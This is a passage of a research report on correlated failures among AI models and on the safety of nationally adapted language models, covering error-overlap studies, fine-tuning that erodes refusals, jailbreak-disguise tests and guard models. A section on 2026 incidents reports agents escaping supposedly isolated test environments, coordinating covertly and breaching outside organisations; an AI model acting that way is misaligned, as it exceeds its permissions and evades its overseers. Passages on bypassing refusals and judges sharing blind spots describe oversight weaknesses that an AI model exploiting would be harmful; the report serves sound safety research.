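Algorithmic monoculture occurs when everyone who makes a certain kind of decision uses the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same parts. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed formally that a shared algorithm can leave a group worse off even if it is more accurate than anything its members would use alone. For example, two employers may each prefer the more accurate algorithm, but if both adopt it, the second no longer notices a good candidate whom the first missed.

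People often explain the danger of relying on similar AI systems by comparing it to farming, where a farmer who plants a single variety can lose the whole harvest to one pest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against settling the question with that comparison. They examine the objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring, and find most of them weaker than they look.

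The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that a person it ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Using two algorithms changes only who those people are. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and all rankings are equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate comes last in two of the six possible rankings, a chance of one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also one in three.

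This answer does not apply well to catastrophes, because the number of AI systems that fail is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan note that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would do better with many algorithms than with one. A hospital that can switch systems is closer to this case, since it needs only one that works.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that using one algorithm everywhere (monoculture) loses information. Several different algorithms can correct each other's errors, much as the average guess of a crowd is often more accurate than a single guess, and using several makes it more likely that unfamiliar candidates get a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that someone could combine the algorithms into one "ensemble" and use it everywhere, with results at least as good, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Their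 reply also assumes that somebody has already built algorithms that err differently. Monoculture does have one safety advantage, which is that inspectors can more easily trace a harmful pattern to its source when a single algorithm determines every outcome.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models together. A government can protect itself against the first by buying a second model, but that adds cost and little protection if the models fail together. The paper also criticises the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, since smaller models built into important services can also cause widespread harm. By the same reasoning, a dozen modest national chatbots built from the same parent model could fail together even if none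 were powerful enough to attract special scrutiny.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran something like Knight and Leveson's test on language models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each.

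Good models agree on most questions because they answer correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time, but the actual pairs matched 60 per cent of the time.

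They then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average (clearly but not exceptionally better).

| | Hugging Face (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random choices | 12.7% | 33.3% |
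| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Hugging Face, where the models are open and often descend from one another, shared origins matter at least as much as accuracy in predicting how similarly two models fail. On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same maker. Kim and colleagues also found that models of similar size make more similar mistakes. Together, these features explain only about a third of the variation in similarity between pairs on Hugging Face and three-fifths on Helm, so a buyer can't reliably predict from a model's description whether it will fail like another.

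Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A hospital that used one as its main system and the other as its backup would have had almost no redundancy on these questions, despite buying from two suppliers.

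Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 1,800 combinations of a CV and a job description. They then simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Not all of this gap is a flaw, because an unsuitable applicant ought to do badly everywhere, but the result shows that applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

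### Why better models may fail more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with capability using a different measure. They start from a score that corrects for chance. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share expected from two unconnected models of the same accuracy. The similarity is

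k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two models were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match in this way on 91 per cent, they exceed chance by 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, so k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version of k also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. By this measure, the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable.

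Shared blind spots matter for more than backups, because developers increasingly use one model to grade or train another. A checker with the same blind spots as the model it checks will approve that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Alibaba's largest Qwen model in the test judged 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers to be right, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

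When a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had different strengths.

Part of the link with capability may come from the tests themselves. If an answer key contains errors, good models that give the right answer will be marked wrong on the same questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions and three faulty keys. This barely affects the results of a weak model that misses 40 questions, but for a strong model that misses only six, half of the apparent mistakes could be errors in the key. The questions that strong models still miss are also likely to be ambiguous or unusually hard, as some of the radar inputs were for the students in 1986.

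Strong models with overlapping errors may still fail together less often than weak models with independent errors, because they make fewer errors overall. If two weak models each err 40 per cent of the time, independently, both err 16 per cent of the time. If two strong models each err 5 per cent of the time and share half of their errors, both err about 2.5 per cent of the time. The strong pair is safer, but its joint failure rate is ten times the 0.25 per cent expected if its errors were independent.

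### Trading agents and a shared rumour

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at actions instead of test answers. They gave seven language models 64 market situations each and recorded what the models chose to buy or sell. They subtracted the part of each decision that was a sensible response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained, each model's own habits, across all 21 pairs of models.

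More capable models had more similar habits. Sharing a provider made no statistically detectable difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies resemble each other more than two weak models from the same company. This is only moderate evidence against a company effect, because the study covered seven models from four companies and only three of the 21 pairs shared a company. Kim and colleagues compared thousands of pairs and did find a company effect, although it was small on Helm.

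Ross and colleagues also calculated how much a mixed group of models helps. If N models have habits with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the group size N grows, but the second stays the same. In the data, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Two models reduce the variance to about 0.016 and eight to about 0.011, but adding more similar models cannot bring it below 0.010. If the models' habits were independent, they would cancel out almost completely in a large group.

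They then simulated a 100-round market that mixed traders run by a single model family with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value if there were more language-model traders. Then the researchers showed every agent commentary unanimously claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language-model traders in the market, the price strayed five to seven times further from the true value than when all the traders acted at random.

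This part of the experiment is better evidence about shared information than about shared flaws, because every agent saw the same commentary telling it to trade on the lower figure. Each simulated market also contained only one family of models, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture would have resisted. But it shows how unrelated systems can fail together, since a Korean and a French model that take their news from the same feed can act on the same false report.

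### Similar answers and similar failures

Multiple-choice tests and trading cover only a small part of what people do with AI. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, studied open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. It found that a model often repeats itself when asked the same thing again, and that different models give answers with similar meanings.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gathered 50 responses from 38 models to each of 100 requests from the same collection. Every pair of models scored between 0.61 and 0.84 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 made the same pun about peanuts.

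Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write differently also fail differently. Differences in meaning did not help predict this, but a measure based on file compression worked better. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it, so two responses with similar patterns compress together into a file not much larger than the file for one alone. Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the characters, measured again, and kept only the part of the difference that the scrambled texts could not explain.

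The same 38 models then answered questions from ten separate tests, and each pair was scored on how often both chose the same wrong answer, with a correction for questions that mislead most models. The pairs with the most different writing patterns shared about half as many of these excess failures as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167 on a scale where 0 is chance). When pairs were compared by difference in meaning instead, the most different and most similar pairs scored almost the same (0.139 against 0.141). The link between writing patterns and shared failures held on all ten tests after adjustment for capability and meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22.

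A ministry that picks two chatbots because their answers read differently would therefore know little about whether they make the same mistakes. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou also note that they compared pairs of models but did not test whether choosing dissimilar ones makes a real system more reliable.

### Shared forecasting errors

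In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with some noise, and compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

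The correlation of 0.77 overstates how similarly the models fail. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people independently wrote down random numbers near 50 per cent, both would be about 50 points too low whenever an event happened and about 50 points too high whenever it didn't. With a typical spread of 15 points in their guesses, their errors would correlate at about 0.9. A high correlation can therefore mean that the models lacked the same information, or only that the questions were hard to predict.

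All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters already tended to be wrong about the same subjects as the models, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. That comparison uses only five subject categories, so it is no more than a hint. If the models did learn the bias this way, developers in different countries could end up with the same errors without using each other's models.

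### Weaknesses that pass from parent to child

Shared ancestry has a more direct effect on whether models fail in the same ways. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) compared groups of models before and after further training on the outputs of the same stronger model, and found that the models had more safety weaknesses in common afterwards. The effect was larger on the group than on individual models, so a regulator who tested each model alone could miss most of it.

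Distillation of this kind easily crosses national borders. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of both Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A government could therefore choose a Llama derivative as its American option and a Qwen derivative as its Chinese one, and end up with two systems that had the same teacher. Readers cannot identify the teacher from the name of the base model, which CNAS records where a project discloses it.

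### What the studies show about countries

None of these studies separates the effect of culture from the effects of capability, training data and ancestry. Ross and colleagues and Spiro tested only American models. Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of sharing a company, but not of sharing a country. Four of the five companies in their hiring experiment were American, and the fifth, Mistral AI, was French.

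Goel and colleagues come closest to an international comparison. Their nine judges came from Alibaba in China, Mistral AI in France, and Meta and Google in the United States, and all nine favored similar models. The shared maker and model family are enough to explain why one Qwen model overrated a smaller Qwen model, so this isn't evidence of national bias. Tieman and Markou removed the few responses that contained more than 20 Chinese characters so that language would not dominate their comparison. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means they did not study whether a model fails differently in Chinese.

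Even with models from more countries, it would be hard to tell why their errors differ. Most national models are either fine-tuned from a foreign parent, which makes them more likely to share its errors, or trained at home with fewer resources, which makes them weaker. Weaker models agree less in their errors, so if a home-trained Korean model made different mistakes from GPT, this could be because of its Korean data or just because it was weaker.

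Researchers could separate these causes by comparing equally capable models that have no common parent model. In LG's own tests, its K-EXAONE 2.5 performs about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If those two shared fewer errors than two equally capable models from one country, national origin would be a plausible explanation. The comparison would have to include questions on local law, medicine and customs in several languages, because local training has little chance to affect answers to general-knowledge questions in English.

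The errors in these studies are also very different from the failures that could cause a catastrophe. Two models that miss the same chemistry question do not necessarily share a tendency to evade human control.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from more than one developer reached outside systems without permission. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The hundreds of copies were not hundreds of independent chances that one would refuse and raise the alarm.

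Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that three of Anthropic's models had similarly broken into real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured, in incidents going back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident at Anthropic in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training also got past network restrictions that month and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the training run.

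These incidents look like a shared failure, since two competitors with separate models had the same kind of accident within a few months. A likely common cause is that both train agents to pursue tasks persistently, then test them in environments that are less isolated than the testers believe. The cause could also lie outside the models. If two developers hire the same contractor to build their test environments, one design flaw can let both companies' agents out, and replacing the contractor would do more good than adding a third model.

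The incidents can't show whether a developer from another culture would have avoided them. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies recruit from the same pool of engineers. The lack of similar disclosures from other countries doesn't prove much either, because developers there may have weaker agents, run fewer such tests, or keep their accidents quiet.

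### What would have to vary

A new system adds redundancy when it lacks whatever made the others fail, so which differences are useful depends on the cause of the failure.

Models trained on the same data are likely to share failures caused by gaps in those data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for simple yes-or-no classifiers. Some errors come from chance events during training, and a developer can reduce these by training again on the same data and comparing the results. Other errors occur because the data contain nothing about a certain group, and only more data can reduce these. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people leaves it out about 37 per cent of the time, while a sample of 5,000 leaves it out less than 1 per cent of the time.

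Cultural diversity could make AI systems fail differently by giving them different training data. Records in a language that the large developers barely cover could teach a model about diseases, crops or frauds that other models' data leaves out. But this depends on developers adding new material. A model trained on Thai translations of the usual English texts will sound more local without having any new information.

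Systems need different parent models to avoid inheriting the same weaknesses, and that includes any models whose outputs were used in training. Buyers can check this only if developers disclose it. If developers use the same method to make models refuse harmful requests, choosing local data may leave the weakness in place, so the method itself has to differ. Systems need separate sources of information to avoid being misled by the same false report. If a commercial filter blocks legitimate work, as it did for the investigators at Hugging Face, a system that runs without that filter is needed. Protecting against a faulty test environment requires another environment or a more suspicious inspector.

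A weaker model can also be a better backup than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with the main system's. Suppose a hospital's main system fails in 2 per cent of cases. If the backup is just as good but shares nine-tenths of those failures, both fail in 1.8 per cent of cases. If the backup is much weaker, failing in 10 per cent of cases, but its failures are independent, both fail in 0.2 per cent. This is a good argument for national models that trail the frontier, provided they really are different and good enough to be used safely on their own for a while.

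Few buyers have a reason to pay for a model that fails differently from the others. Ross and colleagues note that each organisation wants the most capable model it can get, even if organisations would be safer collectively with a mixture. Governments could change this when they buy AI, since they care about what happens when many hospitals fail at once. They would need to see how each model answered every test question, because two models with the same overall score may have missed the same questions or different ones. Goel and colleagues have asked developers to publish these answers alongside the usual scores.

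## Do locally adapted models have weaker safeguards?

A national model that makes different mistakes from its foreign rivals can be a useful backup, but it is also a new weak link if it answers dangerous requests that those rivals refuse. Critics expect such weak links to be common, because most national AI programmes adapt another developer's model and have fewer safety staff than that developer. Researchers have tested hundreds of adapted models, most of them small. Many refuse harmful requests less often than the models they came from, but some refuse more often, and a modest amount of local training can remove most of the unsafe answers. The tests mostly cover everyday harms such as hate speech and fraud. The danger of catastrophe depends more on a few very capable open-weight models, which government institutes have tested separately.

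### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

When developers train a model to refuse certain requests, they teach it when to withhold what it learned from the web about explosives and fraud, but they don't remove that knowledge. According to research reviewed by Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a model turns each request into a long list of numbers, and harmful requests tend to shift those numbers in a consistent direction, which leads to a refusal.

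If the examples used for fine-tuning contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping its refusals, so small changes in the weights can weaken them. The examples also show an assistant that always does what the user asks, which may teach the model to comply more generally. Some research suggests that fine-tuning shifts the structure behind refusals without erasing it, which would help explain why a little repair training can work well.

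Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training can weaken a model's safeguards. They briefly trained Meta's Llama 2 on public collections of ordinary instructions, as a business might do to make the model more useful. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent with one collection and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent with another. Training it to discuss images raised the rate from zero to 18.8 per cent. Further training also weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

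These models are now three years old, and the experiment did not compare languages. To do that, Hawkins and colleagues prepared 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and used software to translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested 357 versions on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. The table shows the share of the English requests that each of three models agreed to answer.

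| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training on the same harmless content made Gemma comply with harmful requests more than twice as often, and made Qwen comply less often. Qwen's improvement is doubtful because it also began to answer fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it.

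Safety tests run only in English can miss weakened safeguards. When Hawkins and colleagues trained a larger Gemma model on the English data, its answers to the harmful English requests barely changed, but the version they trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model. Knowledge test scores didn't reliably reveal these changes either, since they could stay about the same while a model's refusals changed a great deal.

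Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In five of the six models, English data moved it furthest but usually left the refusal rate close to where it started. Other languages often moved it less but changed behaviour more. The Llama models tended to comply after small shifts, while the larger Gemma and Qwen models tended to refuse. A ministry therefore can't predict the effect from the added language alone, because it also depends on the parent model.

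The larger models in the experiment changed less than the smallest, so the results may not apply to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Gentler training also had a smaller effect, raising the small Gemma model's compliance from 30 per cent to between 37 and 45 per cent. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a method that limits how far fine-tuning can degrade a model's safe behaviour, but warns that even a small amount of malicious data can do damage.

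### The Seoul study of sovereign models

National programmes use more varied data than translated questions, so it is worth looking at models that people actually released. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten of them at Seoul National University. (An LLM is a large language model.) They found no accepted definition of a sovereign model, so they wrote one from policy reports, interviews and government plans. A sovereign model has three features:

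- A domestic company or institution develops it, typically in line with national AI plans or with public money.
- Its training data come from the country, or its developers choose them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
- Its makers present it, openly or implicitly, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

This definition is broader than CNAS's, which requires material public investment. The broader definition covers Alibaba's Qwen2 and Mistral AI's models. The other sovereign models were HyperClovaX and Exaone from South Korea, Typhoon from Thailand and Nordic-Llama3 from Sweden. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are adapted from Meta's Llama 3. Chae and colleagues used Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o as American baselines.

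To test cultural knowledge, the researchers asked the models 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. To test safety, they took ten harmful requests and presented each in 75 known ways meant to get past a model's refusals, for 750 attempts per model.

| Model | Language compared | Its culture score | GPT-4o's culture score | Harmful answers to disguised requests |
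|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (United States) | English | 97.0% | 100% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B (China) | Chinese | 85.3% | 81.7% | 32.3% |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | Thai | 45.8% | 72.7% | 34.0% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | Korean | 44.8% | 87.6% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 123B (France) | French | 95.2% | 98.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B (China) | Chinese | 85.3% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3 8B (Sweden) | Norwegian | 61.4% | 95.1% | 70.8% |
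| Ministral 8B (France) | French | 86.7% | 98.1% | 73.6% |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | Korean | 71.7% | 87.6% | not reported |

GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX by 15.87 points in Korean and Typhoon by 26.87 points in Thai. Only the Chinese models beat GPT-4o in their own language. GPT-4o is probably far larger than the eight-billion-parameter models, so it is fairer to compare them with their parent model, Llama 3. Llama 3 scored 47.1 per cent in Thai and 62.4 per cent in Norwegian, slightly above the two models adapted for those languages. All ten models together averaged 77 per cent in their home language and 65 per cent in the others, but with so few models, this difference could be due to chance.

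Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' advice on local customs and their continuations of well-known novels. For advice on Norwegian customs, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5 for cultural fit and Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8. Both Korean models wrongly suggested that guests wear traditional dress to a Korean wedding. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o for cultural fit when continuing a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3), although only three Koreans took part.

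The adapted models did worse on safety than Llama 3, with Typhoon giving harmful answers 2.2 times as often and Nordic-Llama3 4.5 times as often. When ten harmful requests were made without disguise, Llama 3 refused all of them, Typhoon answered one and Nordic-Llama3 answered five. Chae and colleagues note that neither adapted model's developers had documented any safety measures. The two models may have lost their refusals through fine-tuning, as in the experiments of Qi and Hawkins, and nobody appears to have restored them.

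The rest of the table doesn't divide neatly into local and global models. Ministral, which Mistral AI built itself, did worst of all. The large Qwen2 model answered almost twice as many disguised requests as the small one. Llama 3 refused unusually often (a 70-billion-parameter version answered 14.5 per cent), and few models from other developers, whatever their nationality, matched it.

All ten models date from 2024, and the main experiments ended before December of that year. In an additional test, a newer Korean model, Exaone 3.5, scored 75.2 per cent on the Korean questions, ahead of both HyperClovaX and Meta's much larger Llama 3.3. The culture scores are therefore out of date, and the safety rates may be too. Chae and colleagues also used only one set of disguises, and say other attack methods might change the ranking.

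### Repairing a model in Indonesia

Local researchers can also find and fix gaps that global developers have left. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote *IndoSafety*, a safety test for Indonesia, because the usual tests are translated from English. They replaced foreign names and institutions with Indonesian ones and added eight local kinds of harm, such as insults to local religions, ethnic stereotypes and the misuse of the state ideology, Pancasila, to justify abuses. Native speakers checked the questions in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in the regional languages Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

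The first results resemble those from Seoul. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model based on Google's Gemma 2, gave unsafe answers to 19.3 per cent of the main set of questions, compared with 5.2 per cent for Gemma 2. It did worse in regional languages, giving unsafe answers 34.8 per cent of the time in Sundanese. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asia, had the highest rate, at 36.7 per cent. But regional models are not always less safe. SeaLLMs, another model for the region, gave unsafe answers to 8.5 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

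Azmi and colleagues then gave Sailor2 one round of additional training in formal Indonesian on 2,014 harmful questions, each with a safe answer written by GPT-4o. Afterwards they tested it on 500 other questions in each language variety it supports.

| Language variety | Unsafe answers before repair | Unsafe answers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% |
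| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% |

The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although Sailor2 was trained on no safety examples in either language. None of its scores on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by as much as one percentage point. A government could therefore train a model to refuse harmful requests in a language with plenty of data and expect some benefit in related languages with less.

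The test was easier than the one in Seoul because Azmi and colleagues asked their questions without disguising them and took the training and test questions from the same collection. GPT-4o also graded the answers, which may favour a model that has learned to answer as GPT-4o does. In formal Indonesian, unsafe answers to requests for malicious help fell from 39 to 1, and those that exposed private or sensitive information fell from 36 to none. Those that gave false information fell less, from 33 to 15, probably because a model has to know the truth to avoid misinformation.

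Work in India supports the same conclusion. In *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) developed a method that adjusts the parts of a model most involved in a particular language. It lowered the rate of unsafe answers in languages with plentiful, moderate and scarce training data.

Local safeguards also reflect local politics. Azmi and colleagues count it as harmful if a model encourages a region to separate from Indonesia, which many people elsewhere would call political speech. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

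### Filters that fail in African languages

A developer can also protect users with a guard model, a separate model that reads each request or answer and flags anything harmful. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested the main developers' guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They wrote scenarios for each country, and native speakers checked the scenarios and the translations. Each scenario came with two safe and two unsafe requests, so a guard model could not do well by reacting to the topic alone.

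They scored the guards with F1, which falls when a guard misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. A perfect guard scores 100, and random guessing would score about 50 because about half of the requests were unsafe. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while other guards tended to block harmless ones. A hospital in Lagos or Addis Ababa that added one of these filters to a chatbot might have very little protection in the languages its patients speak.

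Azime and colleagues then compared how well models handled risky requests, with a strong OpenAI model as the judge. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 76.0 out of 100 in English and 32.2 in the African languages. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 model scored 78.0 in English and 36.0 in the African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5, a model of the same size that researchers had adapted for African languages, scored 70.0 and 50.6. The English scores alone would look like another case of lost safeguards, but the adapted model handled risky requests better than the general Qwen3.5 model in the languages it is for. It was still far behind GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, which scored 96.7 in the African languages.

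The repair took few resources here as well. Azime and colleagues trained their own guard model with 270 million parameters, and it was competitive with Google's ShieldGemma, which has 9 billion. An organisation could run a filter this small alongside whatever model it had chosen, and because the filter is separate, it would work even if fine-tuning had damaged the main model's refusals.

### Low rates that are not safeguards

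A model can give few harmful answers for reasons other than its safeguards. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete, which they call "incidental non-assistance". This apparent safety will disappear along with the garbling if developers improve a model's Hausa.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tests leading global models and models optimised for Korean on national-security and public-safety risks in English and Korean. When the researchers disguised harmful requests, the models gave less dangerous help in Korean than in English. When the researchers asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were safer in English. Part of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from disguises that worked better in English.

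Automatic graders can err in the other direction. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, repeated an Arabic test on which models had been significantly more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. The developers read a random sample of the answers and concluded that the grading model had wrongly marked many safe ones as unsafe. They then changed the grader's instructions so that an unbiased reply that attacks nobody counts as safe. The correction is plausible, but the developers benefit from a more lenient grader, so an independent team should repeat the check.

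### Willingness and ability

Most of these rates measure whether a model refuses to give harmful answers. For many everyday harms, a model that doesn't refuse is already capable enough to do damage, because almost any fluent model can write an abusive message or give a distressed teenager dangerous advice. One that writes good Sundanese can also help a fraudster reach people whom English-language scams never reached. These serious harms fall on the people a national model is supposed to serve.

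To help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, a model must also supply correct, difficult information that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. Typhoon answered fewer than half of the Thai questions correctly, and a model that weak is unlikely to make the difference for someone building a weapon. Nordic-Llama3's rate of 70.8 per cent is a good reason to keep it out of schools, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model could help cause a pandemic. The ten requests in the Seoul study covered crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. One was about explosives, but Chae and colleagues did not test whether any answer would have worked. IndoSafety and AfriGuard also concentrate on social harms.

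Government institutes have tested more capable models, especially Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, on cyber tasks. CAISI called its safeguards mixed because they blocked some harmful uses but allowed the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). This permissiveness helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after commercial models had refused.

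The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and the British AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it assisted with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance. CAISI gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of the steps involved in exploiting software, which puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights. Its users can access its full ability, while most users of the stronger American models cannot access theirs.

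Other Chinese models do poorly in these reviews too. An opinion article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. In one report, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The article argues for restrictions on Chinese AI, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so both sources may be biased toward stressing the failures. But the British institute took part in the Kimi K3 test, and other researchers can check the result because the model's weights are public.

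These findings make weak local safeguards less important to the risk of catastrophe. Once attackers can download Kimi K3, a weaker national model adds almost nothing to the danger. Accidentally eroding safeguards also matters less when a government adapts an open-weight parent, as many projects do with Llama or Qwen, because a capable attacker could download the parent and strip out its refusals. The erosion still matters a great deal for the government's own users, who use the model as they find it.

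Weakened safeguards matter more when the public cannot download the parent model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Even harmless training could then weaken the model's refusals and give users access to abilities those refusals had blocked, unless the company also filtered requests and answers. A government that trains its own model near the frontier faces the same problem. Open-weight models are catching up quickly (CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026), and South Korea's remaining teams want to reach that level. If one of them publishes the weights of a model that is better at dangerous tasks than anything already available, people will be able to remove its refusals and use those abilities. Before release, its developers would need to measure what the model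 can do without refusals, in Korean as well as English.

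## Do more national projects make the race more dangerous?

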